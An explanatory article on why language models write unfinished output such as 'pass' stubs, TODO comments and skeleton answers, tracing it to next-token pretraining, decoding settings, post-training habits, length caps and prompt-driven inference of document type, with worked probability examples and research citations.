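# Next-token pretraining and unfinished output: why language models write stubs, fragments and skeleton answers

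## What pretraining is, and what counts as unfinished output

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. People use them to write essays, answer questions and build software, but the output is sometimes unfinished. In a typical programming case, the user gives a function's name and a sentence on what it should do, and the model writes `pass`, a Python instruction that does nothing, or the comment "Insert code here". In their paper *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues found effectively empty solutions like these in every model they evaluated.

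Something similar happens in prose. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, shows how the company's model GPT-3 responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained the reply in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A webpage could plausibly contain a list of classroom exercises, in which one exercise is likely to be followed by another.

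*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind that post, has more examples. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three further story assignments. When it was shown a short program and asked what one of the variables was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. Because the researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, the samples show that it happens but not how often. The team does report that GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time.

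Newer models do this too. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) lists "completion traps" in models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 families that had not been trained to follow instructions. One prompt described an overworked pre-med student and asked for an original solution to her problem. Llama-3.1-8B continued with another question about what she should do. Gemma-3-12B continued with a note on partial credit, as if the prompt had come from an exam paper.

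### Pretraining and what comes after it

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, added tokens for the runs of spaces used to indent code, and so represented code with about 30% fewer tokens. The *corpus* is the collection of documents a model is trained on. For Codex, the model in their paper, it was 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The team removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. None of these filters checked whether the code was finished.

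*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token slightly more probability, and repeats this across the corpus. Codex started from a GPT model and was trained in the same way on another 100 billion tokens of code. A *base model* is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or complete tasks.

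The *prompt* is the text that the model continues. Software generates a reply by *sampling*: it draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or an outside rule stops the process. Chen and colleagues needed an outside rule because Codex would otherwise continue past the function they wanted and write further functions or statements. They cut each sample at the first new line that began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign.

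*Temperature* is a setting that changes the odds of each draw. Lowering it makes the most likely token even more likely, whether that token leads to finished or unfinished output. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after a function's description a model gives `return` a probability of 60%, `if` 30% and `pass` 10%. At temperature 1 these odds stay the same. At 0.8 the chance of `pass` drops to about 7%, and at 0.2 to roughly one in 8,000. If `pass` had the 60% and `return` the 10%, a temperature of 0.2 would produce the stub 97% of the time.

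*Post-training* is all training after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps. First, contractors wrote example replies, and the team trained GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Last, the team used the reward model's scores to make well-ranked replies more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the moon-landing request with a sentence about people going to the moon and taking pictures. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That was an interpretation, but GPT-3 did answer the question about the program in half of the samples, which supports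 it.

Pretraining has no *grader*. A grader is anything that scores a whole output by whether it does the task, such as a set of automatic tests, a human judge, or a reward model used in place of a human judge.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Much of the evidence on code comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. Each problem has a *signature* (the line that names the function and its inputs), a *docstring* (a description in English, often with examples), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The model receives the signature and docstring and has to write the body of the function. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training text, already held solutions to many published exercises.

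The score is *pass@k*: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Scoring a single batch of k programs gives noisy results, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and worked out the chance that a random handful of k would include a good one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems,

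where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 20 of the 200 programs for a problem pass, pass@1 for that problem is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. The temperature matters as well. For a mid-sized Codex model the best setting was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when a single success is enough.

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and about 70% with a hundred. GPT-3 solved none. The gap between Codex's two scores reflects the difference between what a model usually writes and what it can write. The higher score can overstate ability, though, because a model with a hundred tries may also hit on a correct program by luck.

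Pass@k does not distinguish unfinished programs from finished programs that contain errors. A function that contains only `pass` and a full program with a mistake in the last line both fail their tests and are scored the same. To count the unfinished programs, someone has to look at the failures.

### Five kinds of unfinished output

| Kind | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | The working body of a function | `def average(numbers): pass` |
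| Placeholder comment | Content, with a note where it should go | `# TODO: handle an empty list` |
| Elision | Existing or required content, with the gap marked | `# ... rest of the code unchanged ...` |
| Fragment that needs missing context | Definitions, files or setup that the code relies on | `return clean(load_rows(path))`, with neither helper defined anywhere |
| Skeleton answer | The substance under the structure | A business plan with the headings "Market", "Costs" and "Risks" and one vague sentence under each |

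These categories overlap. For example, a `pass` under a "TODO" is both a stub and a placeholder. Whether any of them is a fault depends on the request. A teacher who asks for an exercise sheet wants the blanks, and a programmer who changes one line of a long file may not want the other 900 lines back. GPT-3's reply about the moon landing doesn't fit any row of the table, because it never starts on the task, but the same question applies about what the model was continuing.

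Output that is complete but wrong does not count as unfinished. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*. The task was to convert a number to a string with a given alphabet, and the model PanGu-Coder wrote a function that looks up one item in the alphabet and returns it. The function does the wrong thing, but it has a body and nothing in it marks a gap.

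Tambon and colleagues sorted 333 faulty programs from three models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, into ten types of bug, giving a program more than one label if it had several faults. "Incomplete Generation", which covers `pass`, empty functions and code that breaks off in the middle, made up 9.57% of the labels. Misreadings of the task made up 20.77% and overlooked special cases 15.27%. Another 9.57% were "Hallucinated Object", which includes calls to undefined functions. In one example, Codex had to turn a list of file paths into search patterns, and it passed each path to `find_path_to_glob`, a helper that does not exist. That counts as a fragment under the table above. Unfinished work was therefore a sizeable minority of these models' failures, and outright mistakes were the larger part. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often the models left work undone across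 all tasks.

Some output is hard to classify as finished or unfinished. Chen and colleagues print a Codex sample for a function that should return the longest string in a list. It opens with the comment "CODE GOES HERE" and then supplies the code, which works unless the list is empty, when it crashes. A search for placeholder phrases would flag this sample as unfinished, but its fault is an ordinary bug. In another sample, the docstring specifies changes to three variables and the product of four numbers, but Codex changes only two of the variables and multiplies only two numbers. That sample could be classed as either unfinished or incorrect, and published counts of "incomplete" output depend partly on how researchers classify such cases.

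### Five explanations and what each predicts

One explanation for unfinished output is that models imitate unfinished text from pretraining. On this account, a model writes "Insert code here" because those words often follow a function name and a description in its corpus. Chen and colleagues state more generally that a model trained to predict the next token will generate code as similar as possible to its training text, even where it could do something more helpful. If this is the main cause, base models, which have had no post-training, should also leave work undone. The gaps should take forms that are common in the corpus, including its stock phrases. For the same task, a prompt that looks like an exercise sheet should produce more stubs than one that looks like a finished program. Removing unfinished documents from the corpus should make unfinished output less frequent.

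A model may also leave output unfinished because it cannot do the task. In that case, the gaps should cluster on hard problems and shrink as models become more capable, and neither a better prompt nor a hundred samples should produce a working program. To tell inability from imitation, Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a change of prompt, or further training on far less data than pretraining used, is enough to get the task done. GPT-3 passes an informal version of this test, since it answered the question about the program in about half the samples. The figures from Tambon and colleagues also fit inability poorly, because incomplete code made up 9.80% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of the three models, and only 3.55% for PanGu-Coder. Those are shares of failures, however, so Codex may still have left fewer tasks undone overall. Inability and imitation can also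 work together. Tambon and colleagues observed that when a model struggled with a prompt, it sometimes called an undefined helper function whose name echoed the words of the prompt. A model with no good guess at the body of a function may instead write the stub that its corpus makes likely.

Decoding settings, such as temperature, are the rules for drawing tokens. Sampling chooses one token at a time, and an early token that looks good can lead to a poor answer overall. If this were the main cause of unfinished output, the same model with the same prompt would finish far more often at another temperature, and it would give a complete answer a higher probability than the stub it produced. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, looked for such a mismatch and found little sign of it, although the same models often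 omitted required sections or fell short of a requested length. Their decoding test used one simple reasoning task, so the result is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for long programs.

Habits can also come from post-training. The model may learn them from example answers that leave parts out, or from judges who prefer short replies. In that case the base model should finish its work more often than the assistant built from it, and the rate of unfinished output should change sharply between versions of an assistant that share a base model. The best-known case that might fit is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023 that users complained was "lazy" at coding. Other evidence makes it plausible that post-training can add a habit nobody wanted. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had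 told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

The last possible explanation is a limit on length or cost. A provider may cap the number of tokens in a reply. Output cut off by a cap should stop in mid-sentence, at about the same token count each time, and raising the cap should fix it. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports a clear case. Two of the models it used, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, write out long internal deliberation before the visible answer, and this used up the tokens they were allowed. GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. With deliberation switched off, and a higher cap for MiniMax-M2.7 as well, the figures rose to about 95% and 99%. A cap does not explain a one-word `pass`, which ends long before any limit. A company could still cause one indirectly if it trained or instructed its model to keep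 replies short to save money, and the result would look much like a habit from post-training. Published counts do not always separate these cases. The "Incomplete Generation" label in the study by Tambon and colleagues covers both `pass` stubs that look deliberate and programs that ran out of tokens, so the 9.57% cannot be divided between imitation and a length limit.

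## What next-token prediction rewards, and what it leaves out

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower a number called the *cross-entropy loss*, so the first thing to settle is whether unfinished text helps to lower it. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the usual form of the loss, a sum over every document i in the corpus and every position k in that document:

L = − Σᵢ Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁)

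The term p(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, based on all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in *nats*. A token adds 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 50%, 4.61 nats if it gave 1%, and nothing if it gave 100%. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average loss per token.

### The lowest possible loss

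Take all the places in a corpus where the same text comes before the next token. Let q(v) be the share of those places where token v follows, and p(v) the probability that the model gives to v. The average loss at those places is

− Σ q(v) log p(v) = − Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The first sum on the right depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the corpus and the model, which is never negative and is zero only when p(v) equals q(v) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

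Suppose the context is a function's name and description, and that the author left a stub in 20% of comparable documents. A model that gives the stub a probability of 20% has an average loss of −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.50 nats. A model that gives it 1% averages 0.93 nats. A programmer would probably prefer the second model, because it almost always writes a body. Its loss is 0.21 nats lower on each document with a body, but 3.00 nats higher on each stub. Overestimating the stub's probability also raises the loss, to an average of 0.59 nats at 40%. The objective therefore penalises a model that always finishes the work, because some authors in the corpus left stubs.

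The same balance appears in individual training steps. When a document contains the stub, the step raises the model's score for the stub in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the stub's current probability. When the document contains a body, the step lowers that score in proportion to p. If 20% of documents contain the stub and p is 1%, the average push is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 upwards and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 downwards, so the stub becomes more likely. When p reaches 20%, both pushes equal 0.16 and the probability settles.

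Real corpora rarely contain the same long passage twice, so a model has to generalise from similar documents, and the prompt affects which documents count as similar. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) describes next-token prediction as *density estimation*, meaning that the model fits the distribution of its corpus, and argues that common statements can crowd out rare ones. If "Brand A shoes are red" occurs a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. The paper is about facts, but if code behaves in the same way, a model could pick up stubs from function descriptions in general and write them even after the kinds of description that programmers nearly always follow with working code.

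A model that fits its corpus also learns to write remarks no user would ask for. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write docstrings for finished functions, and some contained lines such as "I just found this function online." The team suspected that programmers put less effort into docstrings than into code.

### One token among hundreds

The losses of a document's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole document, so in one sense the loss covers the whole text, but it measures only how well the model predicted that text. The loss is computed the same way for a file full of "TODO" comments as for a file that passes all its tests, because no term depends on whether a program works.

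A single token usually determines whether a function gets a stub or a full body. That token decides whether the programmer has anything to run, but the training loss gives it the same weight as a token in a variable's name. In a file of 500 tokens, the extra 0.43 nats in the example above would raise the average loss per token by less than 0.001 nats.

During pretraining, the model also predicts each token from the original author's preceding tokens, even where it would have chosen differently. This is called *teacher forcing*. If the author wrote `return` and the model favoured `pass`, the next prediction still follows `return`. The model doesn't write a program of its own at this stage, so a grader would have nothing to run. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) recasts next-token training as a form of reinforcement learning in which each token is a complete episode, meaning the stretch of behaviour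 to which a reward applies. In this framing, the reward for `pass` depends only on that token and is unaffected by the missing function body.

Resemblance to human text is a poor guide to whether code works. Chen and colleagues compared Codex's programs with the reference solutions using BLEU, a score for shared wording. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. BLEU differs from the training loss, but both measure resemblance to a text without running the code.

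A model can be scored on whether the gaps it leaves are useful, but this takes a different objective from next-token prediction. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, wanted a code-completion model that leaves a hole where it cannot know what the programmer intends, such as the name of a new variable. An ordinary language model could not learn this, because no large dataset contained their hole symbol or showed how code continues after one. They therefore scored the whole completion. Under their main measure, a completion scores zero if it contradicts the programmer's real code, and otherwise its score is the share of the code's symbols that it filled in. If the real line is `ID = sys.argv[2]`, a completion that leaves a hole for `ID` and writes the rest scores seven eighths, while one big hole scores zero. Cross-entropy loss does not distinguish helpful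 gaps from unhelpful ones, so a model trained on it learns to write `pass` and "TODO" about as often as programmers did.

### How decoding can magnify a stub

Matching the corpus would produce stubs in 20% of samples in the example above. The software that draws the tokens can raise that figure. Suppose that `pass` has a probability of 20% and that working bodies share the other 80% across sixteen different first tokens, with 5% each. At temperature 1 the stub appears 20% of the time. At temperature 0.2 the software raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling:

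0.2⁵ / (0.2⁵ + 16 × 0.05⁵) = 0.00032 / 0.000325 ≈ 98%

The stub now appears in nearly every sample, although the model still gives working bodies four times as much probability in total. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how varied the real solutions are at their first token:

| First tokens of working bodies | Stubs at temperature 1 | At 0.8 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token with 80% | 20% | 15% | 0.1% |
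| Four tokens with 20% each | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sixteen tokens with 5% each | 20% | 26% | 98% |

This magnification happens only when a stub is more likely than any single alternative. That cannot have been the usual case on HumanEval, because a low temperature worked best there for single attempts. The effect is more plausible for open-ended requests that programmers would begin in many different ways.

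Length creates a similar imbalance between whole programs. If a function body has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole body has a probability of only 0.6%. A stub with a probability of 20% can therefore easily be the most likely single output, even when finished programs together hold most of the probability. This may help explain a result from Chen and colleagues, who compared ways to pick one program from a batch of Codex samples. Picking the sample with the highest average log probability per token worked better than picking at random, but picking the one with the highest total log probability, which favours short programs, could do slightly worse than random. They did not report whether the short programs were stubs.

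Ma and Liu's decoding test would not detect this kind of magnification, because here every complete answer is less probable than the stub.

### Where a base model stops

Training documents end with an end marker, which the model learns to predict like any other token. This teaches it where documents end, but the corpus has no marker for the point where a user would have what they asked for. A Python function usually sits in the middle of a file, with more code after it, so Codex could keep writing after completing one. The HumanEval runs therefore needed *stop sequences*, which are strings that made the software cut off Codex's output when they appeared at the start of a line.

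Stop sequences can leave code unfinished. If a program calls a helper function and defines it further down, cutting the output at the next `def` removes the definition. Stop sequences also miss any continuation that doesn't begin with one of them.

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, found cases where a model did not stop in the right place. They asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe small functions in English, and sent each description, with the function's signature, to a Codex model. About 5.5% of the students' prompts led to code with syntax errors, and the researchers sorted these failures by hand. In 88 cases, Codex wrote a complete function and then added incomplete code, despite the standard stop sequences. In another 81, it did not finish a function within the limit of 256 tokens. The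 remaining 27 contained repetitive text or commands from an old version of Python.

In the 88 cases, Codex completed the student's task but kept writing, and the extra text broke the output. A larger token limit might have let Codex finish some of that extra code, but the student had no use for it. Nguyen and colleagues also doubted that a larger limit would help with the 81 functions that were cut off, because the problems needed far fewer than 256 tokens. In 44 of the 196 cases, the student gave up on the problem after seeing the error. The 196 cases exclude `pass` stubs, which are valid Python and cause no syntax error.

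### What low loss guarantees

A low loss means that a model's probabilities are close to those of the corpus on average. A user needs something more specific, namely a reasonable chance of getting a good answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the connection between the two. They define a *coverage profile* for a model:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

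Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from the training data's distribution, π(y | x) is the response's probability in the data, and π̂(y | x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of the data's responses that are at least N times as likely in the data as under the model, so a smaller value is better. If a working program has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.05% under the model, the ratio is 200, so the model misses the program at N = 100 but covers it at N = 1,000. N corresponds to the number of attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when someone draws N responses and a grader picks the best.

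A model can have low loss and poor coverage, because loss averages over everything in the data. Suppose 1% of the responses to a prompt are finished programs, and a model gives them a total probability of one in a million. This adds only about 0.08 nats to its average loss. Another model might give finished programs their full 1% but lose more than 0.08 nats through poor predictions elsewhere. Its loss would be worse, yet a hundred samples from it would include a finished program 63% of the time. The first model would need about a million samples to produce one. In the team's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage better predicted whether any of N samples would be right.

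The KL divergence can also be infinite when a model misses only 0.1% of responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is unusual and a training set of 100 examples happens not to contain it. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives that response a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

Loss is even less informative for long outputs, because the divergence generally adds up over the tokens of a response. A gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A guarantee based only on this total requires about exp(5/ε) samples, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. For a failure rate of 10%, that is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Models need far fewer in practice, and the main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* gives a reason.

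The theorem concerns a model that makes the training data as probable as possible, and so has the lowest loss on it. It assumes that some model of the chosen type can match the data's distribution exactly. A response counts as missed if the trained model underestimates its probability by a factor of at least N. With high probability, the share of missed responses is below a bound that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Part of the bound also shrinks as N increases. The bound is looser for more complex types of model and does not depend directly on response length. In the proof, the model's loss on each missed response is at least log N nats higher than the true distribution's. If the model missed many responses, its total loss would be higher than the true distribution's, so it could not be the model with the lowest loss.

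This is a strength of next-token prediction, since it discourages a model from giving almost no probability to anything that occurs regularly in the data. However, the assumptions are strong, and actual training does not find the exact minimum. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that, for a simplified linear model, the standard step-by-step method can give worse coverage on longer sequences, and that rescaling the steps removes this problem.

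The theorem also measures coverage against data that includes stubs. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that good responses appear in the data with at least some minimum probability, and they do not expect next-token prediction to supply good answers that the data lacks. If 20% of the data consists of stubs, a model with perfect coverage produces stubs 20% of the time. With coverage, repeated sampling can find the finished program, but the first sample may still be a stub.

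Loss is still a useful guide to which of two very different models is better. Among the Codex models of Chen and colleagues, a model ten times larger had a loss roughly a quarter lower, and the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt rose from 2% for the smallest model to 28.8% for the largest. Loss is much less useful for predicting whether a particular model will finish a particular task.

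### Can next-token training produce finished work?

Some critics make the stronger claim that a model trained and run in this way is bound to fail at long tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set out the usual argument, which they credit to the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, its chance of writing 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. If the chance of error is ε, the chance of matching a correct answer of L tokens is about (1 − ε)^L, which falls quickly as L grows.

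That calculation assumes that there is one right answer and that any departure from it is fatal. But a program with different variable names still runs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a single wrong token is fatal only if the output must match exactly. In most language tasks, an error is fatal only if it commits the model to a meaning from which it cannot get back to the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model may have learned a good plan and slipped only while writing it out, in which case software that checks the output and backtracks could correct the error.

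Errors do accumulate in some tasks. Chen and colleagues built function descriptions from simple string operations, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character, and each additional operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. Accumulated errors would explain why long programs go wrong, but they wouldn't explain a `pass` at the start of a function, before errors can accumulate.

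Bachmann and Nagarajan think that teacher forcing causes a deeper problem. They demonstrate it with a puzzle called a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the central starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from the goal, because each point has only one predecessor. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it needs to know which path leads to the goal before it writes the first step.

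During training, teacher forcing reveals each correct step before the model predicts the next one, so after the first step the model can succeed without planning, by looking up the last point in the list and copying the point connected to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still rewards planning, and one step gives too little information to learn a plan from.

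The researchers trained models of two different designs on 200,000 of these puzzles until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size, the models did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the reversed path did much better, which shows that they could do the task in another form. A method that hides the correct earlier steps during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, though in most cases the models could not even fit the training data.

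Later work has not settled the question. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with two paths of five points, and describes the debate over whether it reveals a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still lists shortcuts under teacher forcing among the weaknesses of next-token prediction, and trains models to predict several tokens ahead instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models could fail at stories in the same way, forcing contrived endings onto conflicts they never planned, but did not test this. Code might also be affected, since the first line of a function can depend on a plan for the rest, while `pass` requires no plan. This is speculation, because their experiments used graphs and arithmetic.

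Malach (2023), however, proves in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which a next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. The dataset has to include the intermediate steps of the calculation. The result holds even for linear predictors, which score each possible next token by a weighted sum of the input.

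A single linear rule cannot tell whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1, but two linear steps can do it together. The first writes down an intermediate token z, which is 1 when a + b is at least 2, and the second outputs 1 when a + b − 2z is at least 1. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its *length complexity*. He also trained a fairly simple network with 775 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples with the working shown, and it performed about as well as a model with 7 billion parameters built for arithmetic. *Position* (2025), which studies functions built from small, simple parts, derives Malach's theorem from a more general result.

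The two findings are compatible, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out. In their puzzle, the model would need to work out the reversed path before writing the first step, but the training data never includes that working. Malach's theorem guarantees success only when the data includes it. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that next-token training can never produce finished work, but it does not show that an ordinary corpus contains the right steps. Finished code on GitHub, for example, often appears without the reasoning that led to it.

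Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting the text on the internet can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever writes the list can choose the primes first and multiply them, but anyone predicting a line from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder.

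A model that could predict an expert's code perfectly would have to be able to work out what the expert would write. This is a good argument against the idea that next-token prediction limits a model to shallow imitation, but training may fall well short of perfect prediction. Perfect prediction would also include predicting when the expert leaves a "TODO". A model with all of the expert's ability could still write "TODO" in the same places, because that lowers the loss.

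### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Individual HumanEval problems show the difference between ability and tendency. Chen and colleagues give the chance that one sample from the largest Codex model passes the tests on three of them. It was 90% for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 17% for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for one that reverses a simple scrambling of a string. Codex could solve the last problem in the sense that a hundred samples would include a correct program about 39% of the time, but a single sample would almost always fail.

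Liu and colleagues found a similar gap for facts. On questions about lesser-known subjects, the base model Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 13% of the time, but the right answer appeared in a list of its most likely answers 32% of the time. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 24% and 49%. Some of the additional correct answers may be lucky guesses.

A shortage of finished work in the training data can also affect which skills a model learns. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a corpus in which only some examples show a long, worked answer. In its mathematical model, which uses simple linear predictors, pretraining fails to generalise when those examples are too rare, even though the same predictors can learn the long answers. A corpus with few finished solutions could leave a model with a habit of short answers and less of the skill needed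 for long ones. If the model has the skill, a different prompt can elicit finished answers, or later training can make them more likely by rewarding them.

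## How the prompt changes which kind of document is continued

The text above a function can change how often a model leaves its body empty, possibly because the model uses the prompt as evidence about the kind of document it is continuing. For example, a function signature under the heading "Exercise 3" probably comes from a worksheet, where empty bodies are normal, but the same signature under a copyright notice and imports probably comes from working software, where they are rare.

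Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation and d a type of document. The probability of the continuation is a weighted average over the types:

p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) · p(y | d, x)

The weight p(d | x) is the probability of document type d given the prompt x. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(d) · p(x | d), which is how common the type is multiplied by how likely a document of that type is to contain the prompt.

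Suppose that a prompt consists of a bare signature. Of the documents where such a signature occurs, 15% are exercise templates, 25% are tutorials and 60% are finished source files. Templates follow the signature with a stub 90% of the time, tutorials 30% and finished files 2%. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The chance of a stub is

0.15 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.135 + 0.075 + 0.012 = 0.222

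Now suppose that the file already contains one stub further up. Dividing each of the three terms by 0.222 gives the new probabilities of the types: 61% for a template, 34% for a tutorial and 5% for a finished file. If the functions within each type of document are otherwise independent, the chance that the next one is also a stub is

0.61 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.65

A header can have the opposite effect. It might be a file name or, if the developers added such labels in training, a note of the document's source. Suppose a header is half as likely in tutorials as in finished files, and one-twentieth as likely in templates. The weights become 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 for templates, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for tutorials and 0.60 for finished files. Dividing each by their total, 0.7325, gives 1%, 17% and 82%. The chance of a stub falls to about 8%.

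| What the prompt contains besides the signature | Template | Tutorial | Finished file | Chance of a stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 25% | 60% | 22% |
| One earlier stub | 61% | 34% | 5% | 65% |
| Two earlier stubs | 84% | 16% | 0.2% | 80% |
| One earlier working function | 2% | 22% | 76% | 10% |
| The header | 1% | 17% | 82% | 8% |
| The header and one earlier stub | 12% | 67% | 21% | 31% |

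A low temperature can make these differences much larger. If every working body starts with the same token, a temperature of 0.2 reduces the 22% chance of a stub to about 0.2% and raises the 65% chance to 96%. A programmer who leaves one stub in a file could therefore get a very different result from one who deletes it first.

The formula holds for any corpus, however one sorts the documents, so a model that matched its corpus perfectly would follow it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measures how close real models come. It counts which tokens follow pieces of text in the Pile, the corpus the Pythia models were trained on, and compares the counts with the models' predictions. The two agreed almost perfectly for 20% of the sample. The best matches were mostly templates, boilerplate code and other text that recurs often with a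 single continuation. Among common pieces of text, the models did worst on short ones that could continue in many ways, and a bare signature may be such a case. Longer contexts reduced the mismatch. A real model's stub rate may therefore differ from the corpus average when the prompt is a bare signature, and come closer to it when the prompt includes more of the file.

### In-context learning as inference

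The best-known formal version of this account explains *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 most likely continues with "Polish". Wikipedia biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If the model infers from the examples that this pattern applies, it can supply the nationality.

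In their theory, every document has a hidden *concept*, which corresponds to the document type above. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. To predict the next token, an ideal model averages the predictions under all concepts, weighting each by the concept's probability given the prompt. This is the mixture formula with an integral in place of the sum.

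Xie and colleagues prove that this average settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows. Their proof compares how well each concept explains the examples. If a wrong concept explains them worse on average, its weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. For the stubs, each earlier stub multiplies the odds of a template over a finished file by 0.90/0.02, or 45, and each working function divides them by 9.8.

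A prompt made of examples is an unusual document. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such jump adds misleading evidence. The theorem therefore requires *distinguishability*, which means that in each example the evidence for the right concept must outweigh the error from the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence for the same number of jumps. Even if some concepts are too similar to distinguish, the prediction error falls as the examples get longer.

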